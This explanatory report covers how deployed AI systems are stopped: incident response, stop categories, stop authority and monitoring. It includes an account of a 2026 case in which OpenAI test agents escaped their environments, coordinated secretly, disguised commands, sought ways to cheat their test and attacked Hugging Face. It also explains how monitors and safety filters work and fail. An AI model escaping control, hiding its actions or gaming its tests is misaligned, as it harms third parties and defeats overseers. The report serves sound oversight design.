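# Stopping deployed AI systems: incident response, stop authority and audit evidence

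## What it means to stop an AI system

A company deploys an AI system by training a model, putting it on servers and connecting it to the people and programs that send it requests. The system then answers requests until something interrupts it. A stop is any deliberate interruption of that operation, from disabling one function to shutting down the whole system. Reasons for a stop can include a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, an intruder taking over an account, or an agent deleting files it should have left alone. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as code, browsers and payment systems, with limited human involvement.

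Lawmakers often call the means of stopping an AI system a kill switch. In the narrow sense, a kill switch is a control prepared in advance that stops the system quickly, without new code or a new release. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it with the automatic safety systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. An AI system is harder to switch off than a pump, partly because it has no single obvious place for the switch.

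### The deployment pipeline

A model reaches its users through a deployment pipeline, the chain of checks, releases and serving systems between development and use. Companies arrange it differently, but the usual order is development, evaluation, approval, staged release, serving and monitoring.

During development, engineers train a new model or adapt an existing one with new data, instructions and tools. Stopping at this stage means ending a training run. During evaluation, testers measure what the model can do and how it fails. Tests can need an emergency stop just as products can. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At approval, a named person or committee decides whether to release the model. Refusing release is usually the least disruptive way to stop a system, because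 no customer depends on the new version yet.

In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users first. If those users have problems, the company can pause the release or roll back to an earlier version of the model, prompt, code or configuration. Serving means taking requests, running the model and passing the results to users or tools. Operators have the widest choice of stops at this stage. They can close one account, take away one tool, send traffic to an older model or take the service offline. During serving, operators also monitor the system through logs, measurements and complaints. Monitoring supplies the trigger for a stop, meaning the evidence or threshold that justifies the stop or sets it off automatically.

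The model is separate from the program around it. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email only produces a request. The program that holds the email account sends the message. Because that program is conventional software, the operator can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. To do this, the operator must control every credential and connection that the agent has.

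Feldgoise and colleagues also treat the network, the chips and the data centre, which lie outside the program, as levels where someone could intervene. Each level has at least one owner with technical control over it, who may not be the company that built the model. Each also allows narrow and broad versions of the same action. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything in the building. Blocking an address may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may take several broad measures at once, with more disruption to everyone else.

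### The incident response cycle

Organisations already have routines for computer emergencies, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to them, SP 800-61. The 2012 version described incident response as a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the loop with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Organisations are meant to apply lessons from all six as soon as they learn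 them, without waiting for the recovery to end.

Stopping a system falls mainly under Respond, as a form of containment, which means preventing an incident from spreading. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security tools take some containment steps automatically, such as halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs in isolation), while human handlers can choose and carry out others manually. Responders sometimes deliberately delay containment and move an attacker into a sandbox to gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the attacker may use the delay to compromise other systems.

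The other functions determine whether the stop happens and how it ends. Under Govern, the organisation's policy names the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. Under Detect, staff declare an incident when what they see meets written criteria. Under Recover, they restore the system and confirm that it works normally.

The guide covers only cybersecurity and needs some adaptation for AI. It defines an incident as an unauthorised threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or a violation of law or policy. A chatbot may encourage self-harm without anyone having attacked its servers, and security monitoring might detect nothing wrong. An organisation therefore has to write its own incident criteria for such harm.

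### Three kinds of "off"

Machine builders distinguish three categories of stop, which they take from the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1. The standard, *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers the electrical equipment of machines that workers do not carry by hand. Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines the three categories for a robot arm.

A category 0 stop immediately removes power from a robot arm. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path as it stops. The AI equivalent is an operator killing an agent's process and revoking its credentials at the same time. This is the fastest stop, but it leaves the agent's current task unfinished, so a database might be half copied or an order placed but not paid for.

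In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the robot arm slows down along its path, then goes off once the arm has stopped. An operator can stop a model service the same way by refusing new requests, letting current ones finish and then shutting down the servers.

Category 2 also brings the arm to a controlled halt, but the power stays on and a safety-related control system monitors whether the arm keeps its position. An AI operator can similarly pause an agent by blocking all tool use while keeping the process and its memory, so that investigators can examine it and work can resume. Somebody has to check from outside the agent that it stays paused, because its own statement that it has stopped is weak evidence.

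None of the three is best everywhere. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* bases the choice on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release of gas or pressure that the operators wanted to avoid. The comparison with machines is limited because a robot arm does nothing more once it loses power, but a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and somebody must find and close each of these.

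### Perez's four questions

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, thinks the picture of a red button has misled lawmakers, including those who wrote "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" into the EU AI Act. For Perez a switch is a device, while stopping is something that institutions do, and any arrangement for it has to answer four questions. What can people interrupt, at what point, how fast and with what side effects? Who may interrupt it? What evidence is enough? And whose knowledge counts in making or contesting the decision? He calls these technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing. The answers get worse as the technology gets more complicated. (In the last column, the deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.)

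| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | The whole machine, at once and as a rule safely | The whole process, but in stages | Separate parts; halting one may leave the rest running |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
| What evidence is enough? | A hazard in plain sight | Thresholds fixed in advance | Largely the company's own judgement, on evidence that the system can corrupt |
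| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | Fragments held by developer, deployer and user |

An emergency stop button can go unused even when everyone present has the right to press it and seeing the danger takes no expertise. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

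The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. The campaign seems a likely reason, though two accidents are too few to be sure. Publicity also has risks. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unadvertised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

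Professionals also fail to use stops. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study of landings that go wrong on the approach. The rules require pilots to abandon such a landing and climb away, but they do so in only about 3 percent of cases.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied how AI systems are stopped using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models used the database's summary and up to eight reports to judge whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did) and whether a stop would have been feasible.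 Perez resolved some of the disagreements himself and settled the rest by rules he had registered before applying them to the whole set. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident still counts as unstopped. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day. Government agencies and executives ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. The remaining 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch.

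The 80 percent no-stop share describes the incidents in the database, not all AI failures. People are less likely to report a failure that was stopped before it caused harm, and more likely to report public harms such as deepfakes than quieter failures. The figure looks fairly solid as a description of the database. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, and Perez resolved the remaining disagreements against his own thesis. Resolving them the other way raises the no-stop share to about 86 percent. However, two models can agree on a wrong answer. When Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder ones, he changed the answer for five.

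The reasons for the missing stops are less certain. Perez coded no incident as one in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it, as on the escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and Perez recorded whether the missing element was a technology that someone would have had to build or a legal authority to compel or permit the use of existing means.

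| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Of the 51 technical gaps in the physical row, 15 involve vehicles and 9 involve robots, but 18 involve chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Gaps for agents also lean towards missing technology, with 30 technical and 5 legal, but the sample is small. Perez planned neither breakdown in advance and reports both as exploratory.

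The legal column depends heavily on one coding convention. The rules classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, especially deepfakes, as a legal gap because they treat a duty to remove the material as the main thing missing. Reliably screening such content beforehand is not technically feasible either, so another coder could classify many of these cases as technical. When Perez reverses the 78 cases decided by a tie-breaking form of the rule, the overall legal share falls from 80 percent to as low as 68 percent. But the convention appears in both models' stated reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases, and reclassifying all of those as technical would lower the share to about 41 percent. The finding that physical harms mostly lack a technical means of stopping them does not depend on the convention.

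The distinction between an unused stop and an absent one is also unclear, and the models disagreed about it in 273 of the 972 cases. Typically, the difficulty arises when an operator could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so. One coder may call that stop available, while another may call it absent because nobody could require it. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available but unused. Such an operator can already stop the system, and its own rules can require it to do so without any new law.

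## How a warning becomes a decision to stop

An operator that can stop its own system must still notice a problem and decide what to do about it, usually in five steps. The first is a signal, which is any observation that could indicate a problem, such as a strange burst of network traffic or a customer's complaint. The signal becomes an alert when a tool or a person passes it to someone responsible. In triage, that person checks whether the alert is real and what caused it. A severity rating then records how bad the problem is or could become, and sets who must be told and how soon. Finally, a person or a rule determines whether to stop the system, and how much of it.

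Suppose a shop uses an agent to issue refunds. The signal is that the payment log shows refunds to customers who have sent nothing back. A monitor detects that the total is too high and alerts the engineer on duty. She opens a few cases and finds that the agent is misreading a new returns policy. The shop's written severity scale rates any continuing loss of money as high, so she has to call the head of payments. He stops the agent from issuing refunds but lets it keep answering questions.

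The steps can run in another order. An automatic rule may trigger a stop directly from a signal, and responders often change a severity rating as they learn more.

### Three ways to decide

An automatic stop takes effect as soon as its trigger occurs. If a human must decide, the system keeps running until somebody orders a stop. A default stop starts a timer when the alert arrives and halts the system when the timer runs out, unless someone has shown that the alert is false. All three can handle an obvious emergency, but they differ most when the evidence is unclear or nobody can be reached.

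| Situation | Automatic stop | Human decision | Default stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert is clearly true | Stops at once | Stops when somebody gives the order | Stops on an order, or at the deadline |
| The evidence stays unclear | Has already stopped | Usually keeps running during the investigation | Stops at the deadline |
| Nobody answers | Has already stopped | Keeps running | Stops, if a machine enforces the deadline |
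| The alert is false | Interrupts legitimate work | Costs investigators' time | Costs investigators' time, and some work if they are slow |

When stopping a system requires a human decision, whoever wants to stop it has to justify a visible loss, such as a day of testing, to prevent a harm that may never come. A default stop shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the system running. It suits systems where an hour's interruption would do little harm but an hour's delay in stopping could do a great deal. An automatic stop makes sense where minutes matter, provided that the trigger is reliable or the stop causes little disruption.

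### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing several models it did not intend to release. Some of the tests measured how well a model could break into software, so OpenAI ran them in closed environments without the safeguards of its public products. In July, agents using these models escaped the environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, records several warnings before the attack.

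The first warning came in late May. An internal team saw an agent using a shared server to exchange messages with other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. The team also saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. These observations did not lead to a stop.

On Saturday 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Detection and triage had both worked, since the responders understood what was happening. But the on-call staff judged that the activity was not serious enough and advised that the run did not need to stop.

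Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they had found and brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. At least two groups inside OpenAI had already seen the board, the team in late May and the responders on 27 June. OpenAI let the tests resume on 7 July.

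Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on a new message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. They first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and ran their own commands there that afternoon. By 13 July they had taken credentials and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content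 they reached was five datasets.

OpenAI did not order the attack to end. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company found the intruders with its own AI system, which uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in security data. The system flagged the attack only by connecting several signals. Investigators then wanted to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands. They switched to an open model on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours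 instead of the usual days. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's own security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials on the same internal server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21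 July.

OpenAI's three security alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all fell on weekends. That may be chance, but any company that relies on people to decide should check who is working on weekends.

The only public account of the 27 June decision comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's response, which was outside the agreed scope of their work. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it put this slightly more strongly, writing that they "should have".

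### Where the dates disagree

The published timelines differ in several places, mostly because they measure different things. Hugging Face's timeline, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Fortune (2026) likewise dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI dates the break-in to 11 July. The longer period includes preparation, as the agents took over an outside code sandbox on 9 July and used it as a base. Hugging Face reconstructed their actions from logs on that sandbox. Skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a passage from the Hugging Face timeline that puts the agents inside the company's systems for "roughly two and a half days". This agrees with the two days and nearly ten hours between the first confirmed extraction of data in OpenAI's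 account and the last action Hugging Face recorded.

Programmer Simon Willison built another timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The timeline, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), groups some events under the date of a larger one.

| Event | Dates given | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rebuilds its server | 6 July (OpenAI's report, Wijk and colleagues); under 8 July (OpenAI's post); repairs under 4 July (Willison) | 6 July, at 01:16 UTC |
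| Agents set up a new message board | 16:01 UTC on 8 July (OpenAI's report); about 23:00 for the main board (Wijk and colleagues) | Probably two boards, of which the later became the main one |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July (Fortune, noze); 11 to 13 July (OpenAI's report) | Preparation from 9 July, break-in from 11 July |
| OpenAI first contacts Hugging Face | Under 16 July (Willison); 17 July (OpenAI's report) | 17 July |

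None of these differences changes the order of events. OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in, and two weeks before the break-in it had an alert that was investigated. It began stopping the tests six days after Hugging Face ended the attack.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a new monitoring system for its research models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which look at the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity.

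If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The two half-hours are separate, so an hour may pass between when the system first detects a possible problem and the pause, not counting the time before detection.

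People also have to carry out the pause themselves. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes them as "required" to do so, but OpenAI says they are "expected" to. In late August the company was still building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page, and until that exists, the run continues. OpenAI's post calls fully automatic shutdown for severe cases an "end goal". Perez's airline pilots rarely abandon a bad approach even though their rules require it, which is a reason to want an automatic mechanism soon.

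For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which the model can use tools. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing, it covers every use with tools. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the agents escaped.

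OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power spent on running the monitored models. If a test keeps 1,000 chips busy running models, the monitors need about 200 more. The share varies a good deal between workloads. OpenAI pays for the monitoring itself. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom warns that market pressure will partly determine how long the effort lasts.

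A strict reading of the rule would have required pausing the run on 27 June, because the responders knew that the alert was true and could not have cleared it as a false alarm. But the 30-minute clock starts only for the most severe alerts, and somebody might have rated internal scanning lower. A responder who sees real but apparently harmless activity may also be tempted to call the alert false. OpenAI has said that it is writing severity levels for attempts to get around boundaries and for unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a scale would probably have covered what the responders found if it had been in force in June.

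The main evidence for how well the rule works comes from looking back at the incident. OpenAI says its current monitors, had they been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time for a 30-minute decision. The claim is plausible because the agents were very open in their written reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

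This result still comes from OpenAI testing its own system on an incident it had already studied. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this type of behaviour, which may make the result look better than it otherwise would. It also reports only detection, without a false alarm rate. Other models may reveal less in their written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research, including work at Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning did not always reflect their real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

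Responders also need to be able to trust the record. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of their commands as other commands. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but responders with half an hour have little time to check for better-disguised ones.

### The time budget

A simple formula shows what a delay costs:

harm ≈ rate of harmful actions × (detection time + decision time + execution time + propagation time)

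Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the alert, and decision time runs from the alert to the order to stop. Execution time is how long the control takes to work after the order. Propagation time is how long the stop takes to reach every copy of the system and every queued task.

In one scenario, the shop's refund agent issues one wrong refund a minute, worth $50 on average. The monitor takes 90 minutes to detect the errors, the staff take 30 to decide, the control takes 5 to work, and queued refunds keep going out for another 10. Over those 135 minutes, the agent issues 135 wrong refunds and the shop loses $6,750. The table shows what the shop would gain from improving one thing at a time.

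| Change | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | $6,750 |
| The control works in seconds, not 5 minutes | 130 | $6,500 |
| Staff decide in 15 minutes, not 30 | 120 | $6,000 |
| The alert automatically slows the agent to a fifth of its speed | 99 | $4,950 |
| The monitor notices in 20 minutes, not 90 | 65 | $3,250 |

A faster kill switch saves the shop the least, because the switch causes little of the delay. Slowing the agent down before anyone decides whether to stop it saves more, because the agent then acts at a lower rate for the remaining 45 minutes.

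The formula assumes a steady rate, but real incidents may speed up. If customers tell each other how to get a free refund and the rate of wrong refunds doubles every half hour, the shop would pay about 936 of them over the same 135 minutes. Saving half an hour at any step would more than halve that, to about 446. The formula also works badly when one action does most of the damage. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database in its first minute, stopping it quickly afterwards prevents little of the damage, and the operator would have done better to withhold permission to delete it.

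The July attack had both features. More agents joined after each breakthrough, and a few successes did most of the harm. Hugging Face's daily count of recovered actions peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze. That averages about 320 an hour, so taking 30 minutes to decide would allow about 160 more actions. Fortune reports that most actions in the attack failed, so fewer would be harmful, but 160 attempts may be enough for one to succeed.

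OpenAI's response on 19 July shows that agents can keep acting while people decide whether to stop them. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and the first runs stopped five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's cloud systems. If responders had applied a 30-minute limit to the alert, they would have ordered a pause at 12:33, more than two hours before that.

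Applying the stop everywhere took longer still. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had a little traffic.

### The false-alarm problem

Serious harm is rare in most services, so even an accurate detector produces mainly false alarms. Letting every alert stop the system is the surest way to shorten the decision, but most of those stops would be unnecessary.

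Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a day, one of them harmful. Its detector catches 95 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day, it raises 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so any given alarm has a less than 1 percent chance of being real.

If triage takes 30 minutes per alarm, the company needs about 50 hours of work a day, or six to seven people on eight-hour shifts. They will find nothing wrong in 99 of 100 cases and may start to clear alarms without checking them carefully.

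Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even a perfect detector with the same false-alarm rate would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Adding a second check helps more. Suppose it rejects 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the true ones. A person would then see one false alarm and an average of 0.86 true ones a day, so almost half of the alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would catch about 86 percent of harmful sessions, down from 95 percent with the first check alone. OpenAI's monitoring has a similar design, with cheap detectors in front of more expensive investigators. The calculation assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first, which is hard to ensure when both rely on similar models.

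When harmful behaviour is common, a much larger share of alarms are true. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If the total was 20,000, the same detector would raise 665 true alarms and about 19 false ones. A default stop is therefore much easier to justify for a laboratory's hacking tests than for a shop's chatbot, especially as stopping the tests leaves no customers waiting.

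### Narrow stops first

A company with many false alarms can still act on each one automatically if the action is small. If every alarm took the whole service with 100,000 sessions offline for ten minutes, about 101 alarms would keep it down for nearly 17 hours of the day. If each alarm instead paused only the session that triggered it, the harmful session would stop just as quickly, and only about 100 innocent users would have to wait.

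A stop can apply to a single action rather than a whole session. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. The second model can block the action or prompt the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Detection time is close to zero because the check comes before the harm.

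Narrow stops fail when the harm extends beyond one session. In July, agents in separate test runs shared their findings on a message board, so pausing one agent would have left its findings available to hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Each session may also look harmless on its own, as when an attacker divides a job among many accounts. And if the cause is a faulty update, new sessions keep producing the same problem, so operators have to stop them one after another.

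OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July had a similar weakness. They closed the routes the agents had used, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. Within two days of the rebuild, the agents had found another way out.

To catch such cases, a company has to look at its narrow stops together. Suppose the 100,000 daily sessions come from 1,000 customers with 100 each. Each customer then causes a false alarm about once in ten days. If false alarms are independent, three or more from one customer on the same day should happen by chance only about once a week across the whole service. At that rate, a person could investigate every case, or a rule could suspend the customer's access until someone has investigated. In practice false alarms cluster, because a customer who does legitimate security research will set off the detector repeatedly. The company would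 have to adjust the threshold for such customers.

Counting by customer would not have revealed the July agents, because they all worked for OpenAI. The useful groupings were by evaluation and by shared server. For some events, one confirmed case is reason enough to pause every run of the same kind. An agent crossing a security boundary is one such event, and the agents on the internal server had done this by late June.

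## Who inside the organisation may order a stop

Somebody still has to apply a rule that one confirmed boundary crossing should pause every similar run. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued until somebody shut it down manually around two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that an automatic shutdown had not worked, which left staff in "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

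OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule the month before. The responders had a true alert, and somebody was evidently able to end the run. But once the automatic stop had failed, they seem to have been unsure who should decide to end it.

### What the authority consists of

Stop authority is the recorded right of a named person, role or automatic rule to order a stop. A useful record has seven parts, shown here for the shop whose agent pays out wrong refunds.

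| Part | What the record settles | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may order the stop | The head of payments |
| Deputy | Who may order it if the holder does not answer | The engineer on duty, after five minutes |
| Scope | What the holder may stop | Refunds, but not the rest of the chatbot |
| Conditions | What evidence the holder needs | Refunds above the daily limit, or one confirmed pattern of wrong payments |
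| Time limit | How long the order stands before someone else must confirm it | Until noon on the next working day |
| Duty to report | Who must hear about it, and how soon | The finance director, within an hour |
| Protection from reprisal | What the shop promises the holder | No penalty for a stop ordered in good faith, even on a false alarm |

It is safer for an unconfirmed order to stay in force after the time limit and pass to someone more senior. If the order lapses at noon, the agent starts paying refunds again because nobody looked at the case.

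Anyone authorised to order a stop needs protection from reprisal, because managers can look up what the stop cost but have no record of the loss it prevented. Someone who expects to be punished for an honest mistake will wait until they are certain, and by then much of the harm may have happened.

The right to order a stop should also belong to a role that survives a reorganisation. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is correct, staff at any company can lose track of who holds the right when it belongs to a team whose existence is in doubt. The company should record who takes over the right on the day a role disappears.

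### Deciding and carrying out

A person can have the right to decide on a stop without the technical permission to carry it out, or the reverse. The shop's head of payments may have the authority to halt refunds but no login for the system that issues them, so at three in the morning he needs an engineer to do it. The engineer can kill the agent's process with a single command, but unless somebody has told her that she may, she risks her job by doing so.

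If one person orders the stop and another carries it out, a disgruntled manager cannot shut the system down alone, but both people must be reachable when a stop is needed. Alternatively, each person with stop authority can be given a control that can only stop the system. Because the control cannot restart the system, read customer data or change code, a thief who steals that person's password can do little more than cause an outage.

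Automatic stop rules also need both the technical permission to end a run and clear authorisation from the company to use it. A monitor may detect a violation reliably but lack permission to end the run, or it may have that permission while staff disagree about whether the company meant it to be used. Setting up an automatic stop therefore includes writing down what people should do when it fails.

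### Who can hold it

Under the broadest arrangement, any worker may order a stop. The person nearest the problem often sees it first, and passing the decision to someone else takes time. A customer service clerk who sees an AI agent refund the same order twice needs no expertise to pause that conversation. But she has little basis for deciding whether to shut down the service for everybody, so this right suits narrow stops.

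On-call engineers are awake, know the system and usually have the credentials to stop it. But they may judge an alert by its technical effects, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June, when they found the agents' activity real but not serious enough to stop. A junior engineer may also hesitate to switch off a system that earns the company money.

Many organisations appoint an incident commander to direct the response to each incident. Because the commander hears from everyone working on the incident, they are better placed than a single engineer to notice when two seemingly small problems are part of one larger problem. However, the commander is appointed only after somebody declares an incident, so somebody else must be able to stop the system before then.

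A safety officer is independent of sales targets and release dates, but that independence helps little unless the officer can order a stop when the manager who runs the product objects. One officer working office hours also leaves most of the week uncovered. Executives and board committees can halt an entire business line for months, but they are slow to assemble and depend on what others tell them. They are suited to ordering long or very costly stops and to reviewing stops that others have ordered.

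An automatic rule works at any hour and doesn't depend on an employee who may fear that ordering a stop will hurt their career. But it covers only the conditions that somebody foresaw, and people may wait for it to act instead of ordering a stop themselves, as they apparently did in September.

Most organisations will want several of these at once, with larger stops reserved for more senior roles. But then nobody can order a larger stop while the senior person is asleep. One solution is to pass the authority down when that person doesn't answer. For example, the on-call engineer could be allowed to stop the whole service if the incident commander has not replied within five minutes.

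### One person to stop, two to restart

If one person wrongly stops a system, the company loses some work until it restarts, but a wrongful restart lets the harm resume, perhaps after everyone has stopped watching. Restarts are also rarely as urgent as stops, so there is time to find a second person to approve them. The person keenest to restart is often the one whose project is waiting, so requiring a second approval from somebody without a stake in the project protects against a biased decision.

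In July 2026, OpenAI described a weaker arrangement for one of its long-running models. An automatic monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the monitor was wrong. The user, who wants the work finished, can therefore undo the stop alone. This is a reasonable compromise for a single coding session with frequent false alarms, but it would be a poor way to restart several hundred agents after a security breach.

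The main argument for letting one person order a stop is that the organisation is more likely to reach someone with the authority in time. If each of three holders can be reached within five minutes with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of missing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so at least one can be reached 99.2 percent of the time. If the rules instead require two specific holders to agree, the chance of reaching both in time is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64 percent.

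| Who must answer | Chance within five minutes |
|---|---|
| One named person | 80% |
| Any one of two | 96% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% |
| Both of two | 64% |

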